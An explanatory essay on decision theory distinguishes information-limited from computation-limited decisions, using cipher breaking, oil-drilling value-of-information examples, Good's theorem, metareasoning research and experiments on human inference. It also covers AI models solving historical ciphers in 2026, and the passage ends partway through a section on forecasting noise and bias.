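# Information-limited and computation-limited decisions, and the value of more thinking

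## The two limits on a decision

Decision theory studies how to choose among actions when their outcomes are uncertain. A choice can fall short because the chooser lacked a fact, or because they had the facts but did not work out what followed from them. Someone guessing the top card of a well-shuffled deck has a 1 in 52 chance of being right, however long they think. A chess player can see every piece on the board and may still lose, because nobody can follow all the continuations.

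More thinking, by a person or a machine, helps the chess player but not the card guesser, who needs to see the card. Most practical decisions are limited by both information and computation, and someone who is stuck cannot always tell whether they need to learn more or think more.

### Splitting the shortfall

A decision problem has four parts. The acts are the decider's options. The states are the ways the world might be, including how chance events will turn out. The payoff u(a, s) is a number for how good the result is if the decider picks act a and the true state is s. The beliefs are probabilities, where p(s) is how likely state s is given the available evidence.

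Suppose an enemy will attack along either a northern or a southern road, and a commander must send the only reserve brigade to one of them. Meeting the attack is worth 100 and missing it is worth 0. Based on earlier reports, the attack has a 60% chance of coming along the northern road, so sending the brigade north has an expected payoff of 60 and sending it south has an expected payoff of 40.

To locate the shortfall, it helps to imagine an ideal reasoner: a decider with the same evidence as the real one and unlimited computing power. The ideal reasoner draws every conclusion the evidence supports and then picks the act with the highest expected payoff. It can still be wrong, because the evidence can point the wrong way. Three expected payoffs are now available for comparison:

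- V(real) = Σ p(s) · u(r, s), where r is the act the real decider picks
- V(ideal) = the largest value of Σ p(s) · u(a, s) that any single act a can reach
- V(known) = Σ p(s) · (the best payoff available in state s), for a decider who knows the true state before choosing

The whole shortfall from perfect choice divides exactly in two:

V(known) − V(real) = [V(ideal) − V(real)] + [V(known) − V(ideal)]

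The first bracket is the computation gap and the second is the information gap. The computation gap can't be negative because the ideal reasoner also considered the real decider's act. Nor can the information gap, because a decider who knows the state can always copy the ideal reasoner and choose differently only when another act is better.

A commander who sends the brigade north has no computation gap and an information gap of 40. One who tosses a coin expects only 50, which is 10 less than he would expect from sending the brigade north. That 10 is a computation gap, because thinking briefly about the reports would have recovered it. A decision is information-limited when the decider has used the evidence about as well as possible, so that only new evidence can improve the choice much. It is computation-limited when more or better calculation on the same evidence would improve it. The same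 comparison applies to a single step. The value of information is the expected improvement from making an observation before choosing, and the value of computation is the expected improvement from doing a calculation first.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are meaningful. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the founding mathematical study of ciphers, Claude Shannon gave the example of an intercepted message between Martian invaders, for which any starting probabilities would be nearly worthless. He thought the problem was mild for messages in a familiar language, because only extreme errors in the starting probabilities change the important quantities much.

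### Laplace's demon, and what calculation cannot add

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, for which "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence separates three things the demon needs: a correct model of the forces at work, data on where everything is at one instant, and enough computing power to turn the model and data into a prediction. Newton's laws determine how a ball will bounce, but predicting its path also requires knowing where it is now. Even with complete laws and data, the number of steps in the calculation can grow exponentially. Lawrence adds that Laplace meant the demon as a straw man. The passage comes from an essay in which Laplace offered probability as the way to cope with ignorance.

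The ideal reasoner has the demon's computing power but only the real decider's data. Ignorance of the laws can come from a lack of computation or a lack of data. If existing measurements single out the right law but nobody has done the analysis, the ignorance belongs to the computation gap. If two laws fit every measurement so far, only a new experiment can separate them.

The information gap also covers facts that vary in how obtainable they are. Some sit in an archive where nobody has looked, and some need a measurement that existing instruments could make. Others are beyond everyone's reach, such as the contents of a burnt letter that nobody copied. A person who must choose today lacks all of them, but effort can supply the first two kinds. New instruments can also make previously unobtainable facts obtainable. The Herculaneum papyri, scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in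 79 AD, are too fragile to unroll, so for centuries their text was unobtainable in practice. Researchers now X-ray them and use AI to pick out the writing. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a team in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, a treatise on ethics. The AI analysis was necessary, but it depended on data from the X-rays.

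This follows from a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Suppose some evidence Y bears on an unknown X, and someone computes Z from Y alone. Then Z contains at most as much information about X as Y does. Formally, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity from observing the other. Calculation therefore cannot add information about the world to the evidence. Summarising a report, simulating from it and arguing about it are all ways of computing Z from Y.

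In an early case, Shannon proved that enciphering an already enciphered message with an independent key never lowers an interceptor's average uncertainty about the original message. An interceptor who has both enciphered versions knows exactly as much about the message as one who has only the first, and losing the first version cannot add information.

Calculation can still be useful, because the inequality concerns what an ideal reasoner could extract, and real deciders extract less. A decoded telegram contains nothing that an ideal reasoner couldn't read in the coded one, but a general can act only on the decoded version. The inequality also covers only calculation "from Y alone". A decider who consults a reference book or questions a witness has gained evidence, even if it felt like thinking.

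### One cipher, both limits

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same secret table, called the key, throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 88, so identifying the key takes about 88 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to about 88 well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

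What gives the cipher away is that English is predictable. A letter picked evenly from 26 would carry 4.7 bits of information, and a letter of running English carries about 1.5. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. Most wrong keys turn a ciphertext into gibberish, and each further letter eliminates more of them. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, sets out the standard estimate: after N letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N). At 15 letters that comes to around a million million. At 40 letters it is about one in a million million. The crossover, where the expected number falls to one, is at

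88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. It agreed with his experimental results. With 30 letters there was nearly always a single solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

Suppose the commander now intercepts an enemy order. If the order is one word in a substitution cipher, either NORTH or SOUTH, the interception is useless. Both words have five letters with no repeats, so for any ciphertext the enemy could have sent, as many keys decrypt it to NORTH as to SOUTH. The probabilities stay at 60 and 40 percent however long the staff work. If the order is 200 letters long, the ciphertext almost certainly has only one sensible reading, and the interception helps if the staff can find that reading before the attack. The table gives expected payoffs, averaged over the orders the enemy might send, for a commander who relies on the earlier reports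 whenever the staff fail. Its last row is for a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once.

| Intercepted order | V(known) | V(ideal) | V(real) | Computation gap | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 letters, substitution | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 letters, substitution, unsolved in time | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 200 letters, one-time pad | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

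In all three rows, the commander has an unread message and sends a brigade north on a 60% chance, so the position feels the same. Faster codebreakers would have helped only in the middle row.

Shannon worked through a smaller case by hand, in which the calculation was easy but the evidence was limited. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so there are only 26 keys and anyone can try them all. His text began "creas", from the middle of "increases". The correct reading had a probability of about 3% after one letter, 11% after three, and 37% after four. The other 63% after four letters belonged to a reading that began "pern", so an ideal reasoner would have chosen the wrong one. The fifth letter ruled out "pern".

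The figure of 28 letters is only a guide, because it depends on what the interceptor already knows. If the enemy's word for the southern road had been RIVER, five letters would have been enough, because of the repeated R. Lin tested this on passages from six novels that sender and interceptor both own. At 18 letters, more than 99% of 2.8 million distinct passages had a pattern of repeated letters that no other passage shared. Part of the difference from 28 arises because the classical formula counts keys rather than passages. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 40,320 keys fit the message even when the interceptor has read it correctly. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, uses a slightly higher redundancy, gets 25 letters, and asks for about 31 before anyone trusts a solution. He also notes that a shorter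 cipher can be solved with evidence from outside the ciphertext, such as a good guess that the message contains the addressee's name.

Beyond the unicity distance, the solver has enough information and needs only computation, though possibly a great deal of it. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^12 years to find the right one. Codebreakers don't solve these ciphers that way. They test part of the key at a time, and if each test could halve the possibilities, 88 tests would be enough. Counting how often each letter occurs in a 200-letter message cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of about 10^12. The choice of method can therefore matter far more than the speed of the machine. A weak method also needs a longer message. By Shapiro's figures, a solver who relies only on the frequencies of three-letter groups needs about 63 letters.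 A message of between 25 and 63 letters usually contains enough information to determine the solution, but that solver cannot isolate it.

Longer messages also make a cipher easier to break. Shannon observed that the work is greatest when the interceptor has barely enough text to determine the solution, and falls quickly as more arrives. Extra evidence can therefore reduce the computation needed even when the existing evidence already determines the answer.

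A one-time pad never reaches this stage. Each letter of the message uses a new random letter of key, which adds 4.7 bits of uncertainty, while the redundancy of English removes only 3.2. For any ciphertext, some key produces each possible message of the same length, and all those keys are equally likely. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. Intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change the probabilities of the possible messages, so it can't change any decision based on them. This is no longer true if the sender repeats the key. For a repeating random 16-letter key, Shapiro puts the unicity distance at about 21 letters, and recovering a longer message again depends on doing enough computation.

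### Old ciphers solved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, many unsolved historical ciphers turned out to be limited by computation rather than information. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter, two dozen lines on the positions of French and allied troops, had gone unread for more than 200 years. The model took six hours to do work that might have taken weeks without digital tools. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, The Straits Times reported.

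GPT-6 Astra broke a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, in a similar way. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, reproduces an account in which the only human instruction was to try the unbroken messages on a public web page. The model picked one, chose a repeated place name as a likely piece of the plaintext, and wrote software to imitate the Enigma and the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for Enigma settings. The search produced the key. Schneier writes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that AI is good at problems that involve "lots of searching and testing", which fairly describes the work that remains once a ciphertext is longer than its unicity distance.

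How long a problem has gone unsolved is weak evidence about which limit applies, unless capable people were working on it for much of that time. These ciphers went unsolved for two centuries and had seemed impossible to solve, but that didn't mean the evidence was too thin. Church's explanation was that historians have more important things to do, so many such ciphers are left alone.

Which limit applies depends on whose evidence is counted. Church said he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, so for him the model supplied knowledge as well as labour. For codebreakers as a community, the ciphertext and the relevant knowledge were already available, and only the work remained to be done. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) lists conditions under which current models do best on historical problems. Two of them fit the successes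 closely: the data are already digitised and accessible, and a proposed solution can be clearly proved or disproved.

Some of Tomokiyo's ciphers are still unsolved. He expects that a few may stay that way for years, because an AI has less relevant data to work with. For those, another letter written in the same cipher might help more than a faster model.

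## Pricing a fact and pricing a calculation

A historian with an unsolved cipher could pay someone to search the archives for another letter in the same cipher, or pay for more computer time on the letter already in hand. To choose between them, the historian has to value both in the same units. Decision analysts first learned to value facts, and then found that much the same method works for calculations.

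### What a fact is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a company bidding for a construction contract that would go to the lowest bidder. Howard asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. His answer was the company's expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

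The arithmetic is shorter for a drilling decision. A company can drill at a site where the chance of oil is 0.3. Drilling pays 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there isn't, and not drilling pays 0. The company cares only about its average payoff. If it must choose now, drilling has an expected payoff of

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5,

so the company stays away and gets 0. Suppose instead that someone who knows the truth will reveal it first. Three times in ten the answer is oil, and the company drills and gains 100. Otherwise it keeps its money. Its expected payoff is now 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, so the most it should pay for the truth is 30 − 0 = 30. This is the value of perfect information. For a decider who has already used the evidence in hand as well as possible, it equals the information gap, V(known) − V(ideal).

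Most sources of information are sometimes wrong. Suppose a surveyor offers a seismic reading that is either positive or negative, and is right 80% of the time whether or not there is oil. Pricing the reading takes four steps.

1. The chance of a positive reading is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38.
2. After a positive reading, the chance of oil is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. Drilling then has an expected payoff of about 44.7, so the company drills.
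3. After a negative reading, the chance of oil is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%. Drilling would lose about 35.5 on average, so the company stays away.
4. The expected payoff with the reading is 0.38 × 44.7 + 0.62 × 0 = 17.

Without the reading the company would get 0, so the reading is worth 17. In the general formula, which averages over the possible results e of the observation, max stands for the largest value that any single act a can reach:

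value of information = Σ p(e) · [max Σ p(s|e) · u(a, s)] − max Σ p(s) · u(a, s),

where p(s|e) is the probability of state s after result e. The reading is worth 13 less than the truth because of its errors. Six times in a hundred it is negative when there is oil, and the company misses a gain of 100, which costs 6 on average. Fourteen times in a hundred it is positive at a dry site, and the company loses 50, which costs 7.

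A less accurate reading can be worth nothing. The company drills only if the chance of oil is above one in three. A positive reading that is right 52% of the time raises the chance from 30% to about 32%, so the company learns something about the oil but still wouldn't drill. The reading has value only when its accuracy, q, is above about 54%, and it is then worth 65q − 35. Doctors use the same reasoning when they decline to order a test whose result wouldn't change the treatment.

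### Good's theorem

Information did not have a negative value in any of these cases. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that free information never lowers a decider's expected payoff, and raises it if the information might change the decision for the better. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result on two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954.

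The drilling figures show every step of the proof. Each entry below is an act's expected payoff given a particular reading, multiplied by the chance of that reading.

| Reading | Drill | Don't drill | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Negative | −22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | 0 | 17 |

A company that chooses now must pick one act and accept the total of its column, which is −5 or 0. A company that waits for the reading can take the better entry in each row. In every row the better entry is at least as large as the entry for any particular act, so the sum of the better entries is at least as large as any column's total. If g(a, e) stands for the entry for act a and result e, then

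Σ max g(a, e) ≥ max Σ g(a, e),

where the sums run over results and each maximum is over acts. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. Nothing in the proof depends on what the payoffs are for, which is one reason why information appears on lists of convergent instrumental goals, things useful as means to many different ends.

The proof also depends on other assumptions. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking must be free in every respect, including time and missed opportunities. Looking must also leave the outcomes of the acts unchanged. Skyrms cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel more. Reading a free plot summary would spoil the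 novel and leave them with the biography.

The decider must also expect to respond well to what they learn. Someone who knows they will misread the result, or will read it correctly and then choose the worst act, has reason not to look.

The decision-maker must also be able to tell what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, where a glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. The viewer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so neither is worth buying before a look. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so a viewer who looks is certain to lose 60 cents. The viewer can't correct for this, because they don't know exactly which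 three positions the glance has left open. If they did, they would know that the hand was at the middle one. The case is open to dispute, because a viewer who came away 80% confident in the middle position would bet correctly and gain from looking.

Finally, the choice to look must not itself be evidence about the facts in question. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would take it alone. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, and recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms notes that someone who follows this theory would refuse a free look inside. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and the predictor would have foreseen this, so agreeing to look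 is a sign that the closed box is empty. Schwarz constructs cases in which the theorem also fails under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. In one of them, a predictor has arranged the prizes according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window.

None of these difficulties affects the drilling company. Surveying a site doesn't move the oil, and the amount of oil there doesn't depend on anyone's prediction.

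### Treating a calculation as an observation

Now suppose the company already owns the survey recordings, but nobody has run the software that turns them into a positive or negative reading. Everything else is the same as before, including the 80% accuracy.

By the same four steps, running the software is worth 17. The value of an observation depends on which results are possible, how likely each one is and what the decider would do after each, whether the results come from a field instrument or a computer. If the reading captures everything the recordings reveal about the oil, further processing adds nothing, and the remaining 13 can come only from a new observation such as a test well. Averaged over what the recordings might contain, the company has a computation gap of 17 and an information gap of 13.

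Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, used this approach to choose how to analyse a bidding problem. Matheson considered complete analysis, numerical approximation and Monte Carlo analysis (which averages many random trials), and included clairvoyance for comparison. Each was valued by combining the payoffs of the original decision with a model of what it would reveal.

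Good's theorem also extends to calculation. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that shifts a decider's probabilities without making anything certain. Skyrms then removed the need for outside evidence, so the theorem can cover a person whose probabilities change just from thinking about a subject. It holds if they trust the result in advance. For example, their present probability for a claim, supposing that thinking will bring them to 63%, must also be 63%. The drilling company meets this condition. Processing will bring its probability of oil to about 63%, with a chance of 0.38, or to about 10%, with a chance of 0.62, and the weighted average is the 30% it holds now.

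In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) applied the idea to a program that advises doctors in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she may go into cardiac arrest. If they aren't failing, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, but the calculation takes time that she may not have.

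Horvitz and his co-authors wrote φ for the probability that the program would report if it could finish. Before it finishes, φ is an uncertain quantity like any other, so the program can have a probability for each value that φ might take. If U(a, φ) is the expected payoff of act a when the probability of failure is φ, and m is the average of φ under the program's present beliefs, then

value of perfect computation = Σ p(φ) · max U(a, φ) − max U(a, m).

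With 0.63 and 0.10 as the possible values of φ, and oil in place of respiratory failure, the formula gives the company's 17.

The program can also estimate the value of a shorter calculation by averaging over the estimates it might have when it stops, then subtracting the loss from the delay. It should keep calculating while the result is positive. In tests on a network of 37 linked medical variables, one method kept an upper and a lower limit on φ, and the distance between them halved about every 36 seconds on the computers of the time. The doctor should use the ventilator if φ is above a certain threshold, so once both limits are on the same side of it, further calculation can't change the decision and has no value. Horvitz and colleagues found that this could happen well before the calculation was complete.

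A rough method can be better than a thorough one once their costs are counted. Horvitz had made this point two years earlier in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. Suppose full processing of the survey costs 10 and a quick run with 70% accuracy costs 2. Full processing brings a net gain of 17 − 10 = 7. The quick run is worth 65 × 0.7 − 35 = 10.5 before its cost and 8.5 after it. If the company can have only one, it should choose the quick run.

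### Where the likeness fails

The recordings and the software already determine the reading. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner must be certain of anything that follows from what it knows, so an ideal reasoner with the recordings would give a positive reading a probability of 1 or 0 and would gain nothing from processing them. The company's 38% is reasonable only because the company hasn't looked at what is on its disks and can estimate the chance from its experience of other sites.

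That excuse isn't available when the reasoner can see the whole problem. Someone who is asked whether a particular 50-digit number is prime can see every digit. About one number in 115 of that size is prime, so a probability of about 1% seems sensible. If they notice that the number is odd, the probability doubles. Each small calculation changes the estimate, but arithmetic already settles the answer, so a coherent probability would have to be 0 or 1 from the start. A bounded reasoner therefore has no coherent prior over logical facts to put into the formula. The condition that Skyrms relies on can still hold, but it expresses trust in one's own future thinking, and that trust may be mistaken.

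A mistake of this kind can make free calculation harmful. Suppose the software was written for a different kind of rock and is right only half the time at this site. The company still believes the 80% figure and drills after every positive reading. Its true expected payoff is 65 × 0.5 − 35 = −2.5, worse than the 0 it would have had if it had left the disks alone. An instrument whose accuracy was overstated would do the same harm. Good's theorem is about the payoff that deciders expect given their own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that they will benefit when those probabilities are wrong.

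Another difference is that working out what a calculation is worth takes calculation too. Four lines of arithmetic are enough for the oil company, but harder problems need far more. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied a decider with limited time to evaluate several options before choosing one, such as a robot that can test for gold, silver or copper at different sites. They say the model also covers a computer evaluating its options, provided that updating its beliefs after each step is easy compared with the evaluation. They proved that finding the best first step is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. It stays NP-hard even if each option needs at most one step of evaluation and can turn out to be worth only −1, 0 or 1.

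In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues examined an agent that must decide at every moment whether to act on its current plan or spend more time improving it, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that finding the best policy for thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem, but it still takes appreciably longer. The agent must therefore divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan, and making that division well also takes time, which leads to an infinite regress. A more immediate obstacle is that the agent may have to run its planning program to the end to know exactly what more planning would achieve, when it is too late to choose whether to keep planning.

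In practice, a quick estimate has to end the regress. Sometimes an upper limit on the possible gain is enough. The oil company knows that learning the truth is worth 30, so it can reject any survey or processing job that costs more than 30 without estimating its accuracy. Horvitz and colleagues suggested using a computer's idle time to study how quickly its methods usually converge, so that the figures are ready when an urgent case arrives.

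### One step ahead or the whole sequence

The definition that later researchers adopted comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who worked on the control of reasoning around 1990. As Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, restate it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Evaluating that exactly is usually out of reach, because it requires a plan for every result that later steps might produce. Russell and Wefald's shortcut was to price each computation as if it were the last:

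one-step value = (expected payoff if the decider acts right after the computation) − (expected payoff of acting now) − (cost of the computation).

This estimate is called myopic. A decider who uses it does the computation with the highest one-step value, and stops when none is positive. The rule is optimal when each further step helps less than the one before, but it fails when the gains come late. Suppose processing the survey takes two stages, each costing 5. The first only cleans the recordings, and the second produces the reading. The first stage alone can't change the decision, so its one-step value is 0 − 5 = −5, and a myopic company never starts, even though the whole sequence is worth 17 − 10 = 7. Conitzer and Sandholm observe that real algorithms often have a set-up phase like this, during which the answer doesn't improve.

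Callaway and colleagues measured the loss on small problems where they could compute the best policy exactly. In one, a program chose among two to five options of unknown quality and could simulate them before committing, but simulation was deducted from its reward. After these deductions, the best policy averaged 0.66 and the myopic rule 0.60. A program that always deliberated for as long as it could averaged 0.20, so in this test too much thinking reduced the reward far more than too little.

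They also found a way to do better without planning the whole sequence. Before subtracting the penalty for computation, the value of continuing in the best way must be at least the benefit of one step and at most the value of perfect information, and both limits are fairly easy to calculate. Their program learned from practice how to weight these limits and a third quantity, the value of perfect information about only the facts that a given computation bears on. On the same problem it earned 99.1% of what the best policy earned. The right weighting depended on the size of the penalty. In a simpler problem, where a program only had to decide when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the one-step estimate alone matched the true value when the penalty for each step was large. When the penalty was small, the value of perfect information mattered more, because a program that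 can take many steps may get most of the way to the answer.

Looking further ahead can also make the estimates worse. Lin and colleagues gave their agent a one-step rule that assumed the next round of planning would improve its estimates by no more than the last round had. They tested it in a simulated grid world where winds helped or hindered movement. In the version where the agent stayed put while thinking, it did better than every simple alternative at every penalty for thinking they tried, even though they had tuned only the alternatives. This was partly because the agent recalculated after every step, so the one-step rule could still lead to a long stretch of thinking. The agent performed poorly when they extended the forecast over several rounds, because each guess relied on earlier ones and the errors accumulated.

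The one-step rule did badly in a world where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it planned. Each time it stopped to plan, it drifted somewhere unfamiliar, where it had no record of how much planning usually helped, so it stopped to plan again and drifted further. Planning for one to three steps at the start and then moving was close to the best possible policy.

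## Testing which limit applies

The oil company knew it had unprocessed recordings. Most decision-makers don't know how far they fall short of an ideal reasoner, so they can't calculate either gap directly. They can instead change one thing at a time and see whether their results improve.

### Two curves and four scores

The test needs a set of similar decisions whose outcomes will become known, because one good or bad result may be luck. It has four steps.

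1. Choose a score, such as the percentage of correct answers, and record it with the present evidence and the present amount of computation.
2. Freeze the evidence and increase the computation in stages, for instance by doubling the hours of analysis each time. Plot the score at each stage.
3. Return the computation to its starting level, add evidence in stages, and plot the score again.
4. Increase both together at least once.

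If the first curve rises by more than chance would explain, there was a computation gap. The evidence didn't change, so the improvement must have come from extra work on information that was already there. If the first curve is flat and the second rises, the decision is probably information-limited, though a flat curve is a less reliable sign than a rising one.

Suppose a team of analysts predicts which of two roads each enemy convoy will take. The table gives illustrative percentages of correct predictions.

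| | One hour of analysis | Ten hours of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Present reports | 60 | 62 |
| Present reports and aerial photographs | 75 | 83 |

Nine more hours with the current reports add 2 points, while the photographs add 15 without any extra analysis, so the team is mainly information-limited. Once it has the photographs, the same nine hours add 8 points because there is more to analyze. The test result therefore holds only for the team's current situation.

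The limit is harder to identify in the case of the commander's intercepted order. If the order has five letters, adding codebreakers leaves the expected payoff at 60. If it has 200 letters and the present staff can't solve it in time, the payoff is also 60. A longer order and more codebreakers together raise it to 100. A commander who skipped the fourth step would see no gain from either change alone and might conclude that nothing could help.

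### When the ideal answer can be calculated

An experimenter who designs a task knows how the evidence was generated, and can calculate what an ideal reasoner would choose. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues used such a task in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016) to study why people make mistakes when they combine uncertain clues. Their 63 participants watched sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three per second. All the cards in a sequence came from one of two or three decks. Each deck favoured stripes at a particular angle, but the decks overlapped heavily, so a single card was weak evidence. After the last card, participants said which deck they thought the cards had come from.

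The best method is to work out how strongly each card favours each deck, add up the results and choose the deck with the highest total. Even this method is sometimes wrong, because the cards can mislead. Participants did worse than the best method, and their extra errors could have come from misjudging the angles, combining the clues badly or slipping in the final choice. A slip in the final choice can happen only once per sequence, whereas the other two errors can happen with every card. The unexplained variability in participants' choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so slips in the final choice couldn't be the main cause.

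To separate errors in seeing from errors in inference, the researchers ran a second experiment in which a tone sometimes told participants to judge only the last card. On those trials, participants could reliably distinguish angles about 2.4 degrees apart. Poor eyesight could explain their errors on whole sequences only if that figure were 21 degrees. After allowing for all the sources of variability at once, the researchers attributed 89% of the unexplained variability to inference in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

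Variable choices don't prove that the reasoning is random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argued that much of the variability researchers blame on noise in the brain comes from poor methods of inference. Drugowitsch's third experiment tested this by showing each sequence again later without telling the participants. A person with a fixed but faulty method would make the same choice both times, but participants often didn't. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about a third of the shortfall to consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest cards, and about two-thirds to random variation.

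In a later experiment of the same kind, participants were right 76.9% of the time. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart calculated in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* that the best possible inference would have been right 87.0% of the time, after allowing for errors in seeing. The participants' 23.1-point shortfall from perfect accuracy therefore consisted of a 13.0-point information gap and a 10.1-point computation gap.

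The share of the loss caused by imprecise computation depends on how good the evidence is. In a visual search task described in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, that share was 92.6% when people could look for as long as they liked. It was only about a third when they saw four items for 67 milliseconds, probably because they saw the items less clearly.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated cases

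Outside the laboratory, investigators rarely know the rules that produced the evidence. If the same situation occurs many times, though, they can estimate the best possible prediction from the record. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, used such estimates to measure how much of the achievable improvement in prediction a theory delivers:

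completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best).

Here E_naive is the error of a simple guess, and E_theory is the theory's error on new data. E_best is the irreducible error, meaning the error of the best possible predictor that uses the same facts about each case as the theory. The researchers estimated E_best with a lookup table. They recorded the average or most common outcome for each distinct situation in one part of the data, then tested the table on the rest. With enough repetitions of each situation, no theory that uses the same facts can do much better than the table.

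They first applied the measure to 179 students who had put a cash value on each of 50 lotteries. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat risk, reduced the error to 68.43, and the lookup table could only reduce it to 65.58. The theory had therefore achieved 92% of the possible improvement. The error could not reach 0 because different students valued the same lottery differently, and no formula based only on prizes and probabilities could predict those differences.

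Better predictions would need facts about the students. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) sorted students into three groups by their answers on five of the lotteries. When the table also included each student's group, its error on the other lotteries was 55.45, although this test used a different selection of students and lotteries.

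The result was very different when people tried to imitate a fair coin. The task was to give the probability that a person's eighth "flip" would be heads, given the first seven. Always answering 50% gave an error of 0.25, a theory that people switch too readily between heads and tails gave 0.2492, and the lookup table gave 0.2441. The theory was only 14% complete, so there was room for a better theory using the same seven flips.

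A completeness score applies only to the cases tested. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a theory that people playing unfamiliar games with three possible moves differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The theory was 68% complete on games where no move was always worse than another, and 97% complete on games where one move was clearly best against a random opponent.

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting completeness together with a measure of how much conceivable behaviour the theory rules out. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) returned to the lottery data, taking the parameters of prospect theory from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the students' answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, while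 a rival called disappointment aversion kept 3%. Someone with only prospect theory and the earlier studies would therefore have lost about a third of the theory's advantage, and could have recovered it only with data from the students.

### Forecasts of one-off events

Elections and treaties don't repeat in identical form, so a lookup table is no use for them. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical method for such cases, the BIN model, which compares two groups of forecasters across many different questions.

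They illustrate information, noise and bias with two flips of a fair coin. A forecaster who knows nothing else should give two heads a probability of 25%. If she learns the result of the first flip, she should change her forecast to 50% for heads or 0% for tails. This variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. If she mistakenly relies on an unrelated flip, her forecasts vary just as much but don't correlate with the outcome, so the variation is noise. If she thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she starts at 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

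For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when Z*, the sum of all the signals that bear on it, is above zero. If Z is the forecaster's own estimate of that sum, then

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

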